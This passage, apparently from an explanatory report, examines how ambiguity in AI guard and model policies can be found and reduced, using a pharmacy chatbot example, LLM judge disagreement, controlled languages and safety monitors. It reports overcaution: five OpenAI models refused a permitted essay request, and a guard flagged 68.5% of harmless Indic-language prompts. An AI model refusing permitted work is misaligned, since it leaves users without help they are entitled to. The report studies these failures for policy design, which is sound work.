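The last column is a best case, because it is easy to match problems to a checklist when you already know the problems. The student teams found about a fifth of the ambiguities in their document, and a busy manager checking a policy they wrote might do no better.

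### What a text check can find in advance

Ambiguous pronouns are the best target for software. English has few pronouns, so a list of them can be nearly complete, and Frattini and colleagues' results suggest that ambiguous ones cause misunderstandings. In a policy of a page or two, a person can check every pronoun in a few minutes, so false alarms hardly matter.

Unclear grouping is harder to detect. Patterns find some common forms with "and" and "or", but the railway patterns would have missed "unless", which affects more of the pharmacy's labels than anything else in the policy. An operator could add "unless", "except" and "only" to the list and check, wherever one appears, which part of the sentence it applies to.

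Lists of vague words catch vague adjectives and adverbs fairly well, because the same ones are vague in most documents. They miss phrases like "health advice", which are made of ordinary words. A policy's main categories are usually phrases of this type, so a tool that uses a list could report few problems and still miss the most important vague term. A language model that writes clarifying questions has a better chance of finding it.

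Software can detect missing information when the wording shows a gap, such as a number without a unit, but nothing in the wording shows that the age limit is missing. Conflicts aren't visible in the wording of a single rule either, so finding them means comparing rules with each other. The pharmacy's four rules make six pairs, which an inspector can check in one sitting. A policy with 2,940 categories, as many as HaloGuard has, makes more than four million pairs, too many to compare by hand.

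## Detecting ambiguity by comparing how readers apply the policy

An operator can also look for ambiguity by giving several readers the same policy and messages and comparing their labels. The readers can be people, different language models, or one model with different instructions. If they disagree about a message, the policy may be ambiguous about how to label it. This method applies the idea of nocuous ambiguity to whole messages instead of single pronouns.

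The method can find problems that no word in the policy reveals. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) points out that a case the text doesn't cover has no keyword to search for, and becomes apparent only when somebody specifies the details of a particular situation. For example, nobody is likely to notice that the pharmacy's policy lacks an age limit until a fifteen-year-old asks for something.

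Readers can also disagree about how to apply a policy that sounds clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) therefore measures ambiguity by how far people with different values and jobs would disagree about whether particular actions comply with a text. Searching the text for suspicious phrases is a poor substitute for this comparison, even when strong models do the searching. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studied conversations in which people wrongly believe that they agree. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out the ambiguous expressions in these conversations, their choices overlapped with the real sources of disagreement by only 43.8% and 50.0%, respectively.

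### Measuring disagreement

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues measure disagreement about a message by its entropy. Let P(y) be the share of readers who give message s the label y. Then

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the readers split evenly. If three of five readers block a message and two allow it, D is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97. A split of four to one gives 0.72.

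The table applies this to three exchanges with the pharmacy's chatbot. The votes are invented, and the readers keep strictly to the text of the policy.

| Exchange | Block | Allow | Entropy | Manager's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks when the shop closes, and the chatbot answers | 0 | 5 | 0 | allow |
| A customer asks whether to take cough syrup with ibuprofen, and the chatbot answers | 3 | 2 | 0.97 | allow |
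| A ten-year-old customer asks for the strongest hair bleach, and the chatbot recommends one | 0 | 5 | 0 | block |

Comparing the panel's answers reveals the ambiguity about cough syrup but not the problem with hair bleach. The policy permits risky products if "they" ask. A ten-year-old customer who asks for hair bleach is both a customer and a child, so the exception applies whichever group "they" refers to. The readers therefore agree that the policy permits it, and only the manager can tell them that the policy is wrong.

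### Five models and 56 rules

He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The original rules were guides for choosing between two answers, so the researchers reworded each as a requirement on a single answer. Five open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, complied with each rule.

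On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. They disagreed most often on a rule that the answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination, where at least one judge dissented in 94% of conversations. The rule's average entropy was 0.81, which implies that the judges split three to two in about half of all conversations, so a single eccentric judge can't explain the disagreement.

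Much of the disagreement probably arose because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, an answer that never mentions equality might break the rule, or the rule might not apply, but the judges could answer only yes or no. The pharmacy's duty to "always help customers use what they bought safely" has the same defect, since a reply about opening hours doesn't help anyone use a purchase safely.

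### Which readings the models preferred

The researchers also told the judges how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from how lawyers interpret statutes. Under "Narrow", the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under "Broad", it does whatever best serves the rule's purpose, even if that departs from the literal text. The other ten are more specific, such as treating a list as complete or assuming every word adds meaning.

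To find out how the models interpret rules without instructions, He and colleagues took the conversations where Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts and checked which one the uninstructed verdict matched. On average, all five models matched Broad more often, but the result varied by rule. Broad readings entirely dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most models matched Narrow more often on a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions.

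An uninstructed labeller is therefore not neutral. The models' default verdicts also tended to match strategies that give general terms their full scope, so a labeller that reads this way would probably apply "health advice" to borderline messages and block more of them. But it might read the duty to help customers just as broadly and allow more. The pharmacy therefore can't predict which way its guard will err when two rules overlap just from knowing that the model reads broadly.

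Giving all five judges the same strategy usually made them agree more. The best strategy for the equality rule cut its entropy from 0.81 to 0.55. No strategy was best for every rule, and some strategies made no difference or increased the disagreement.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

If disagreement can be measured, software can try to reduce it. He et al. chose five rules that caused a lot of disagreement between the twelve strategies. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied all twelve strategies. A smaller Qwen model then rewrote the rules in one of two ways.

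The simpler way used prompts. The smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the readers and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The software kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01. The other way used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The reward was

0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (similarity to the original wording)

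The table gives the best revisions, with the wording shortened, and their average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had kept back.

| Original: the answer must... | Revised: the answer must... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
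| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions. The average entropy would be 0.413 if exactly one of the twelve readers disagreed with the others in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in only about 8% of conversations.

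However, the first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. An answer about spreadsheets neither opposes nor promotes torture, so every reader can pass it under the new rule. This settles a real ambiguity by choosing the weaker of two possible rules, which may not be the one Anthropic wanted. Seven people checked the revisions, and for each of these five, a majority thought the meaning had mostly survived. But the torture rule's average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved).

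The prompted method did much worse on this check, failing it for four of the five rules. One of its revisions replaced the duty to minimise long-term risks with a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. Readers would agree on how to apply this rule because hardly any answer contains a song. Low entropy can therefore mean either that a rule is clear or that it gives the same verdict on nearly everything.

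Rewarding similarity to the original is only a partial safeguard, because the software compares the two texts character by character, and adding "not" to a rule can reverse its meaning while changing very few characters. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a revision matches the rule-maker's intent, and they recommend that people review the result.

### Binocular labelling

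Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a method that keeps people involved throughout. They needed very clear policies to train CoPE, their guard that reads a policy at run time, and they found unclear passages by comparing the labels produced by two wordings of the same policy. They call this binocular labelling:

1. A person drafts the policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites it in words that are as different as possible, while keeping the meaning, style, format and length. People tidy up clumsy phrases.
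3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labels the same content twice, once under each wording.
4. The team sets aside everything that got the same label twice and reviews only the mismatches, deciding which label follows the original policy more faithfully.
5. The team revises the policy in light of these cases and of the explanations that SafetyKit gives for its labels.
6. The process starts again from the second step, and ends when the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

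Reviewing only the mismatches saves a lot of work. Suppose the two wordings each flag 100 of 1,000 posts, with 90 in common. The F1 score is then 0.9, and people need to read only 20 posts. But those 20 are a substantial part of the 110 posts that at least one wording flagged, so a policy can come close to the threshold and still have many contested cases. After the last round, the team settled the remaining mismatches by hand.

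CoPE's training method required clear policies. For each subject, such as hate speech, the team wrote policies ranging from very permissive to very strict. The same post appeared in the training data several times, with a different policy and often a different label each time. To do well on this data, a model has to use the policy rather than rely on what hate speech usually looks like. This works only if the policy determines the label, so the team also excluded criteria that depend on anything outside the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

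The team defines a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply in the same way, but the threshold measures something slightly different. Binocular labelling compares the labels that one reader, SafetyKit, gives under two wordings of the policy. A high score means that SafetyKit is not sensitive to the phrasing, though another reader might still apply both wordings differently from SafetyKit.

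A model that rewrites the pharmacy's policy has to put the "unless" exception somewhere. If it writes "The assistant must never give health advice" as a separate sentence, its version has only the narrow reading. A labeller that reads the original widely will then produce mismatches, and the pharmacy will discover the problem. But if the labeller also reads the original narrowly, the labels will match and nobody will review the cough-syrup question.

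CoPE did well on most subjects. Its F1 score for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. Its F1 score for harassment was only 73%, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the cause was inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject.

The team took its content from public collections, so it did not have to generate examples, and most of the labels came from SafetyKit. Binocular labelling also produces labelled data for a single policy, so an operator could use it for a fixed-policy guard. But a pharmacy without users would have to generate the messages, and if they are all typical, they will get the same labels under both wordings.

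### A stress test with 300,000 queries

Another way to get revealing cases is to write them so that two principles conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* to test model specifications, the long documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave.

The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity". They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had models write a user query that forced a choice between the two values. They also wrote versions in which the user already favours one side, because these are harder to answer neutrally. In one query, the user asked whether an internet company should charge poorer rural areas less than wealthy cities.

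Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the queries. Claude 4 Opus wrote a seven-point scale for each of the two values in a query, from strong opposition (0) to strong support (6), and the researchers used these scales to score the answers. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the query's disagreement score. For example, if half the models scored 6 on that value and half scored 3, the disagreement score would be 1.5. Of more than 300,000 queries, over 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of the models.

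These totals are little help in assessing any one document, because the twelve models didn't share a specification. The researchers therefore looked more closely at five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the company's published Model Spec. Three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether the answers complied with it. The OpenAI judge, o3, was also one of the five models under test. All five answers failed in 0.7% of the queries with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most. When the answers differ widely and all of them fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer.

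The increase is large, but in about 90% of the most divisive queries, at least one answer still passed. Disagreement therefore made a contradiction in the specification more likely, but not probable. Some of the contradictions look real. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions and also restrict dangerous information. When a request is risky but could serve legitimate research, a model can break one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

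Some disagreements between the models wouldn't matter for a guard, which only has to allow or block. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. All the answers complied with the specification, but Zhang and colleagues see a gap in it because it doesn't favour the more helpful ones.

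The disagreement between the three judges is closer to the problem a labeller faces, because all three applied the same text to the same answers. Of the 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most disputes came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

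In one dispute, a parent asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one that contained no false statements. Claude judged that leaving out established theories violated the factual accuracy requirement, while o3 judged that it didn't. In another, a chatbot gave a simplified example of how banks assess loans, and the judges disagreed about whether it needed a disclaimer. OpenAI could say in one sentence whether leaving facts out counts as inaccuracy, and in another whether educational examples count as financial advice. Disputes like these are more useful to a policy writer than an entropy score because they show which questions the policy needs to answer.

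### When disagreement has another cause

Readers can disagree about a clear policy because one of them makes a mistake. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested this by rewording policies and counting how often model judges changed their verdicts. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of the changes had a reasonable explanation, because either the case was ambiguous or the new wording wasn't quite equivalent. But 18% to 43% occurred on clear cases, under rewordings that should have made no difference. Some of these rewordings moved an exception to the front of the policy, which might change what seems important. Excluding these, the range was 15.1% to 34.4%.

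In one of these failures, an AI agent had correctly refused a plainly illegal request. The judge labelled the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe when the policy listed an unrelated exception first. Binocular labelling would flag such an example, and a person would have to recognise that the policy wasn't at fault. The quality of the judge matters a great deal, since the effect of equivalent rewording on clear cases was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and 21.5% for a Gemini model.

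The message itself can also be ambiguous. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates ambiguity in the content being labeled from ambiguity in the guidelines and from differences in the labelers' behavior. A customer who asks whether a cream is safe for "my boy" may have a son or a dog. The pharmacy could check for this by rewriting the message to say which one the customer means and asking the readers to apply the policy again. If they now agree, the policy didn't need changing.

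Finally, readers may understand the policy in the same way but disagree about what is harmful. Oesterling and colleagues identified this as one of three causes of disagreement. It is a particular risk when the readers are models from different companies, which train them towards different standards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training data and methods also shape how models behave, so gaps in the specification can't fully explain the differences they found.

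### When agreement hides a shared misreading

A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, but a missed ambiguity is worse because nobody reviews the messages on which all the readers agree. A panel misses more ambiguities when its members make the same mistake more often.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two readers. Take messages that the manager would allow, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each reader wrongly blocks one. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both block it is

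p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two readers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time, so comparing their answers exposes nine in ten of the first reader's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models, both are wrong about 6% of the time, and the comparison exposes only four in ten.

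Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. Gorbett and colleagues compared readers built from the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one kind of reader, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

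*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

Legal questions are perhaps the closest of these tests to interpreting a policy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so at least one model answered correctly on about nine in ten of the questions the majority got wrong.

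A panel that is bad at choosing labels can therefore still be good at finding messages for a person to check, as long as the operator looks at the dissents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that a model's single answer hides rival interpretations. A majority label also hides them. The drawback of looking at dissents is that in a panel of 15, somebody dissents on many clear questions too.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested more directly whether models disagree about the same things as people. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, each labelled by 100 people. The models were unanimous on 319 examples, and on 9.1% of those they contradicted the majority of the people. If the models' errors had been independent, this would have happened about 0.02% of the time. The entropy of the models' votes correlated at only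 0.30 with the entropy of the people's votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Some of the contradicted verdicts may be reasonable, because the human majority isn't always right about a doubtful sentence. Even so, a useful panel would have split on the doubtful sentences.

Using one model for every reader is even riskier. In He and colleagues' results, the equality rule divided the five models more than any of the other 56 rules did, but it was the most stable rule when Qwen2.5-32B alone applied all twelve strategies, with an entropy of at most 0.029. The rule against torture was among the least disputed between models but the third most disputed between Qwen's strategies. If the pharmacy had used only one model with a dozen different instructions, it could have missed its worst rule and spent its time on one that caused little trouble.

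Readers can also agree with one another while departing from the policy's text. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all five OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues argue that this broke the Model Spec, which then required models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and included a similar example about a tobacco company. One could defend the refusal on grounds of factual accuracy, which the document also required. Comparing the models' responses would not have revealed this question, because they all agreed.

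Gorbett and colleagues suggest checking for shared errors without correct labels by showing each model a statement and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. The pharmacy could ask its labeller separately whether a message is allowed and whether it is forbidden. This would catch contradictory answers but not a narrow reading of "unless", because a labeller with that reading will consistently answer that the cough-syrup question is forbidden and not allowed.

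### Choosing readers and cases for a short policy

If the operator can find a few people, they make better readers than models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per example carried as much information as four to six independent labels, while labels from the nine models carried as much as slightly more than two. The estimate assumes that annotators are interchangeable. Still, four employees who label 50 messages without discussing them would probably tell the pharmacy more than a large panel of models. But employees know the shop, so they are more likely to share the manager's assumptions and less likely to notice what a generator would miss. At least one reader should therefore have only the text to go on.

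If the pharmacy uses models, it should mix strong and weak ones, because the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones had a correlation of just 0.07 in Hossain and colleagues' tests. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their dissents will be mistakes, and someone has to review them. That work is reasonable for a two-sentence policy but may not be for one with 2,940 categories, where an operator might send a person only the cases in which a strong model also dissents.

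After the first few readers, each additional one adds little. Five of Kohli's nine models supplied 90% of the panel's independent information, and three or four of the twelve strategies used by He and colleagues captured most of the disagreement that a single model could produce.

The choice of messages probably matters more than the number of readers. A random sample of customer messages would mostly be questions about opening hours and deliveries. The pharmacy could borrow Zhang and colleagues' idea and have a model write, for each pair of its rules, messages where following one rule seems to break the other. An employee could label ten messages for each of the six pairs in less than an hour. Pairing the ban on health advice with the duty to help customers use their purchases safely would almost certainly produce a message like the cough-syrup question.

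## Writing policies in restricted language

Once an operator knows where a policy is ambiguous, somebody has to rewrite it. Engineers sometimes write specifications in a controlled language, a version of English with fewer words, fewer sentence patterns or fixed rules of interpretation. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 of them.

Kuhn rates each language from 1 to 5 for precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Ordinary English gets 1 for precision and 5 for expressiveness, while propositional logic, which joins statements with "and", "or" and "not", gets the reverse. More precise languages tend to be less expressive (the rank correlation is −0.66), so a policy writer usually has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

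Simple words don't make a text precise. Randall Munroe's *Thing Explainer* describes complicated machines using only about a thousand common words. *The Controlled Natural Language of Randall Munroe's Thing Explainer* (Kuhn, 2016) puts the book's language in the same precision class as ordinary English, because Munroe restricted neither the grammar nor the meanings of the words. A word list like this wouldn't help the pharmacy much, since "they" and "it" are among the most common words in English.

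### Attempto Controlled English

Attempto Controlled English looks like ordinary English, but software can translate every sentence into a single statement in formal logic. Fuchs and Schwitter, in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, describe the original version, which they designed for software requirements. It requires verbs to be active and in the present tense, and it bans "must" and "might", although later versions allow such verbs.

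Fixed rules settle the meaning of many sentences that would otherwise be ambiguous:

- A pronoun refers to the most recent noun phrase that matches it in gender and number.
- A phrase like "with a code" belongs to the verb. "The customer enters a card with a code" therefore means that the customer uses a code to enter the card.
- A clause starting with "who" or "that" belongs to the nearest noun, so a writer who means that the card has a code can write "a card that carries a code".
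- "Or" allows both options unless the writer uses "either ... or".

The software then shows the writer a paraphrase of how it interpreted each sentence. If the paraphrase is wrong, the writer has to reword the sentence.

The pharmacy's policy shows why this check matters. In "unless they ask for it", the most recent plural noun before "they" is "children", and the most recent singular noun before "it" is "health advice". Attempto's pronoun rule would therefore resolve the ambiguity by making the exception apply when children ask for health advice, which is surely not what the manager meant. The manager would have to notice this in the paraphrase. "Unless" is also missing from the connecting words that Fuchs and Schwitter list, so the writer would have to use "if ... then" and decide what the exception covers.

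Attempto does not settle what "health advice" means. Fuchs and Schwitter leave users to decide how they use a word "and bear the consequences". Users add their own nouns to Attempto's dictionary, and the software treats a compound noun as a single item without working out its meaning from its parts, so the pharmacy could replace "health advice" with "X" without changing the policy's logic.

Some sentences don't fit into this kind of logic at all. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of "he seeks...", which the parser doesn't recognise. The pharmacy's exception depends on what customers ask for, and "asks for" raises a similar problem because a customer can ask for a product that doesn't exist.

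### EARS

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is much less ambitious. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published it in 2009. It has no parser, only five sentence templates:

| Use | Template |
|---|---|
| Always true | The *system* shall *do something*. |
| Response to an event | When *something happens*, the *system* shall *do something*. |
| During a state | While *something is the case*, the *system* shall *do something*. |
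| Unwanted situation | If *something goes wrong*, then the *system* shall *do something*. |
| Optional feature | Where *the product has a feature*, the *system* shall *do something*. |

Writers can combine the templates when a requirement has more than one condition. They must state the conditions first, then the system responsible, then what it has to do.

The templates don't restrict what goes into the slots. "If a reply is inappropriate, then the guard shall block the reply" is a valid EARS sentence, but the labeller still has to decide what "inappropriate" means.

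### The pharmacy policy rewritten

Before anyone can rewrite the policy, the manager has to make some decisions. Suppose that customers may have health advice if they ask for it, that nobody should recommend risky products to a child, and that the age limit is 16. The new policy could start with definitions:

- **Child:** a customer whose messages show that they are under 16.
- **Requested:** the customer's latest message asks for the advice, or for a product of that kind.
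- **Restricted product:** a product with a label that rules out use by people under 16.
  - *Includes:* adult-strength painkillers, hair bleach.
  - *Excludes:* peanut snacks, shampoo.
- **Health advice:** telling someone what they or another person should do, take or avoid for their health.
  - *Includes:* doses, and whether two medicines mix.
  - *Excludes:* general facts about illnesses and products, and directions or warnings printed on the package.
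  - *Example:* "You can take both" is health advice. "Conjunctivitis can affect one eye or both" is not.

The rules follow the EARS templates:

1. If a reply gives health advice that the customer has not requested, then the guard shall block the reply.
2. If a reply recommends a restricted product that the customer has not requested, then the guard shall block the reply.
3. While the customer is a child, if a reply recommends a restricted product, then the guard shall block the reply.
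4. The guard shall allow every reply that rules 1 to 3 do not block.

The guard now allows an answer to the cough-syrup question, because the customer asked. It blocks recommending hair bleach to a ten-year-old, which the old wording permitted. The new wording makes helping customers a default instead of a duty, because a guard can allow help but can't make the chatbot offer it.

| Problem in the old policy | What settles it | Does EARS require this? |
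|---|---|---|
| How far "unless" reaches | each ban has its own condition | yes |
| Who "they" are, what "it" is | nouns replace the pronouns | no |
| Whether one question permits advice for the rest of the conversation | the definition of "requested" | no |
| "Children", and the missing age limit | the definition of "child" | no |
| "Could harm children" | the definition of "restricted product" | no |
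| The ban against the duty to help | rule 4 and the exclusion for printed directions | no |
| "Health advice" | nothing settles it fully | no |

The templates settle the scope of "unless", but most of the other improvements come from the definitions, which an operator could write in ordinary prose.

"Health advice" is now narrower but still vague. The definition settles how to label the description of conjunctivitis that Mazza and Levi's judges couldn't agree on, but not "Most people take this one with food", which one reader could call a general fact and another a tactful instruction. More examples would settle more cases, but customers will keep finding sentences that could be labeled either way.

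### Evidence that restricted language helps

Most of the evidence concerns human readers. Kuhn reports that two studies of a controlled English for aircraft documentation found significantly better comprehension, especially of complex texts and among non-native speakers. Other studies found similar effects that were not statistically significant. Another study found Attempto easier and faster to understand than a common formal notation. *How Controlled English can Improve Semantic Wikis* (2009) reports that people with no relevant training quickly understood Attempto sentences in an experiment. These studies tested reading, so they don't show that an untrained manager could write in Attempto.

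Mavin and colleagues tried EARS on an airworthiness regulation's requirements for engine control systems and reported improvements over conventional wording. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case study by the people who designed the templates.

Language models may also benefit from restricted language. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a controlled language that divides a prompt into labelled parts, such as the model's role, its constraints, its variables and the steps it should follow. A language model converts ordinary prompts into this form, and a tool checks them for errors such as a variable of the wrong type. The paper reports that models give better responses to the converted prompts.

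However, a constraint in their language is a short label followed by free text. A prompt could pass the check with the constraint "Safety: do not give health advice unless they ask for it", because the grammar doesn't restrict the wording of the free text.

None of these studies used a controlled language to write a policy for generating classifier data. To measure the benefit for guards, researchers would have to train one guard from an ordinary policy and another from a controlled version with the same intended meaning. A third version that adds definitions but keeps the ordinary sentences would also be worth testing, since the definitions may account for most of any benefit.

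### Specifying both sides of a boundary

Each of the 29 harmful policies in *HaloGuard 1.0* has a section on what is forbidden and a section on permitted uses of the same subject. The developers complete both sections before generating any data. For every harmful subcategory, they also list the words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with it. The entry on using accelerants for arson, for example, lists "pour pattern" among the shared words and fire-investigation reports among the likely confusions.

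The generator then writes examples in pairs. Both messages in a pair share a topic and use similar vocabulary, but one has a harmful purpose and the other a legitimate one, such as legal analysis, journalism or detection. The software reports an error if any harmful subcategory lacks a harmless counterpart. When the developers split the data, they keep each pair together, so the guard is never tested on one half of a pair after training on the other. In the finished dataset, 35% of the records are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless messages.

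A guard trained this way can't simply learn to block certain words. The pharmacy's rules depend on whether the customer asked, not on the customer's purpose, so its pairs would have to differ on that point, like the test pairs suggested earlier.

HaloGuard's smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached an average F1 score of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks. The best of the other open guards compared, which has seven billion parameters, reached 87.0%. The guards have different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the pairs.

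The developers also reviewed 1,420 cases in which their guard disagreed with a benchmark's label. They judged each case by their own constitution:

| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 731 | 51.5% |
| The guard was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| The constitution left the case ambiguous | 41 | 2.9% |

The first row includes requests such as "Tell me a joke about men", which a benchmark had labelled harmful. Some of these labels may have been correct under the benchmark's own standard. The small number of ambiguous cases suggests that a detailed constitution lets its own developers reach a verdict nearly every time, but it doesn't show that independent readers would reach the same verdict.

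A guard can also misapply a boundary that the policy defines precisely. In the multilingual tests, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages such as Hindi, compared with 22.1% in English. The constitution was the same for every language, and the developers attribute the difference to limited training data.

One of the developers' quality checks could help any operator find mistakes in a policy. A model compares each example with the constitution and rewrites those that have drifted from it, and the developers log the changes. If the harmless examples for one policy keep turning into usable instructions for causing harm, the developers take this as a sign that the policy or its generation prompt is badly specified.

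### Computing the label before writing the text

In HaloGuard's pipeline, a generator still has to interpret the policy's sentences. *Narrow Decision Models* avoids this by having code set the labels. Its model routes court communications to the right office and rates their urgency. For each synthetic communication, the software first picks a set of facts, including the type of legal act, the deadline, and whether a court has granted an injunction. Fixed rules then turn these facts into labels. For instance, an injunction means an urgency of at least 3, and a deadline in hours means 4. The software assembles a text that expresses the facts only after setting the labels.

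The pharmacy could do the same with four facts about each exchange. Write A for "the reply gives health advice", H for "the reply recommends a restricted product", Q for "the customer requested it" and K for "the customer is a child". Rules 1 to 3 become

block if (A and not Q) or (H and not Q) or (H and K)

Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, and the formula blocks eight of them. The manager could check a table of all 16 in a few minutes. In one of them, a child asks for health advice, which the new policy allows because no rule forbids it. The manager may never have considered that case, and could find it in the table before a customer raised it.

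Once the code has chosen a combination, the generator only has to write a matching exchange. It no longer interprets "unless", but it can still write an exchange that doesn't match. If it interprets "health advice" differently from the policy, it may write a general remark about food and tablets for an exchange in which A is supposed to be true. The label will then be wrong even though the code is correct.

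*Narrow Decision Models* describes a check for this kind of error. A simple classifier trained on one set of text templates identifies the legal act in the others, and any templates that read as a different act are then rewritten. The paper also warns about examples that contradict the facts. If a communication is supposed to have nothing to do with the institution but its text names the institution as a party to the lawsuit, the model learns something false.

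Their early results are modest. On four invented organisation charts that were not in its training data, the model sent 37.6% of communications to the right office, compared with 15.2% for a method that matched words in the descriptions. A later version, trained further on real documents, agreed with an existing classifier 91.2% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence about computed labels, because the existing classifier, itself a language model, labelled the real documents.

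### Where translation from prose goes wrong

Many operators already have rules in ordinary English and would prefer a model to translate them. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for laboratory safety rules. Their system turns each rule into six fields: the type of constraint, the substances involved, the actions it applies to, the condition to check, the severity, and what to do about a violation. For example, a warning against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite applies to pouring, transferring and mixing. Its condition is that the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance. Software turns the fields into a monitor, which checks each action a simulated laboratory robot proposes and can change or block it.

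Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules and paraphrased them to get 812 examples, which five annotators reviewed. They trained a model on these and tested it on rules from sources it hadn't seen. It was fairly good at identifying the actions a rule applied to, with an F1 score of 79.4%, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. This second figure may understate its accuracy, since they note that their scoring can fail to match equivalent conditions such as "temp > 80" and "80 < temp".

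A separate test shows where the protection gets lost. The researchers wrote 70 unsafe scenarios and replayed them with different sets of monitors:

| Monitors | Unsafe scenarios caught |
|---|---|
| None | 7 of 70 |
| From the best automatic translation | 41 of 70 |
| From the annotators' own translation | 54 of 70 |

Even the correct translations missed 16 scenarios, because the system had no type of monitor that could detect them. For instance, it couldn't track reactions that give off heat, however clearly a rule described the danger. The automatic translation missed another 13. An operator who tested only the translation would overlook the first 16.

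In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events occurred in 39.5% of episodes with an untrained translator and 23.8% with the full system. Both setups used monitors, so the improvement came from better translation rather than from adding a guard. The safety system logged these events itself, so it may have missed dangers that none of its monitors covered.

A laboratory rule is easier to translate than most of a pharmacy's policy, because software can look up what a container holds but has no similar way to check whether a sentence is health advice.

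### Precision and intent

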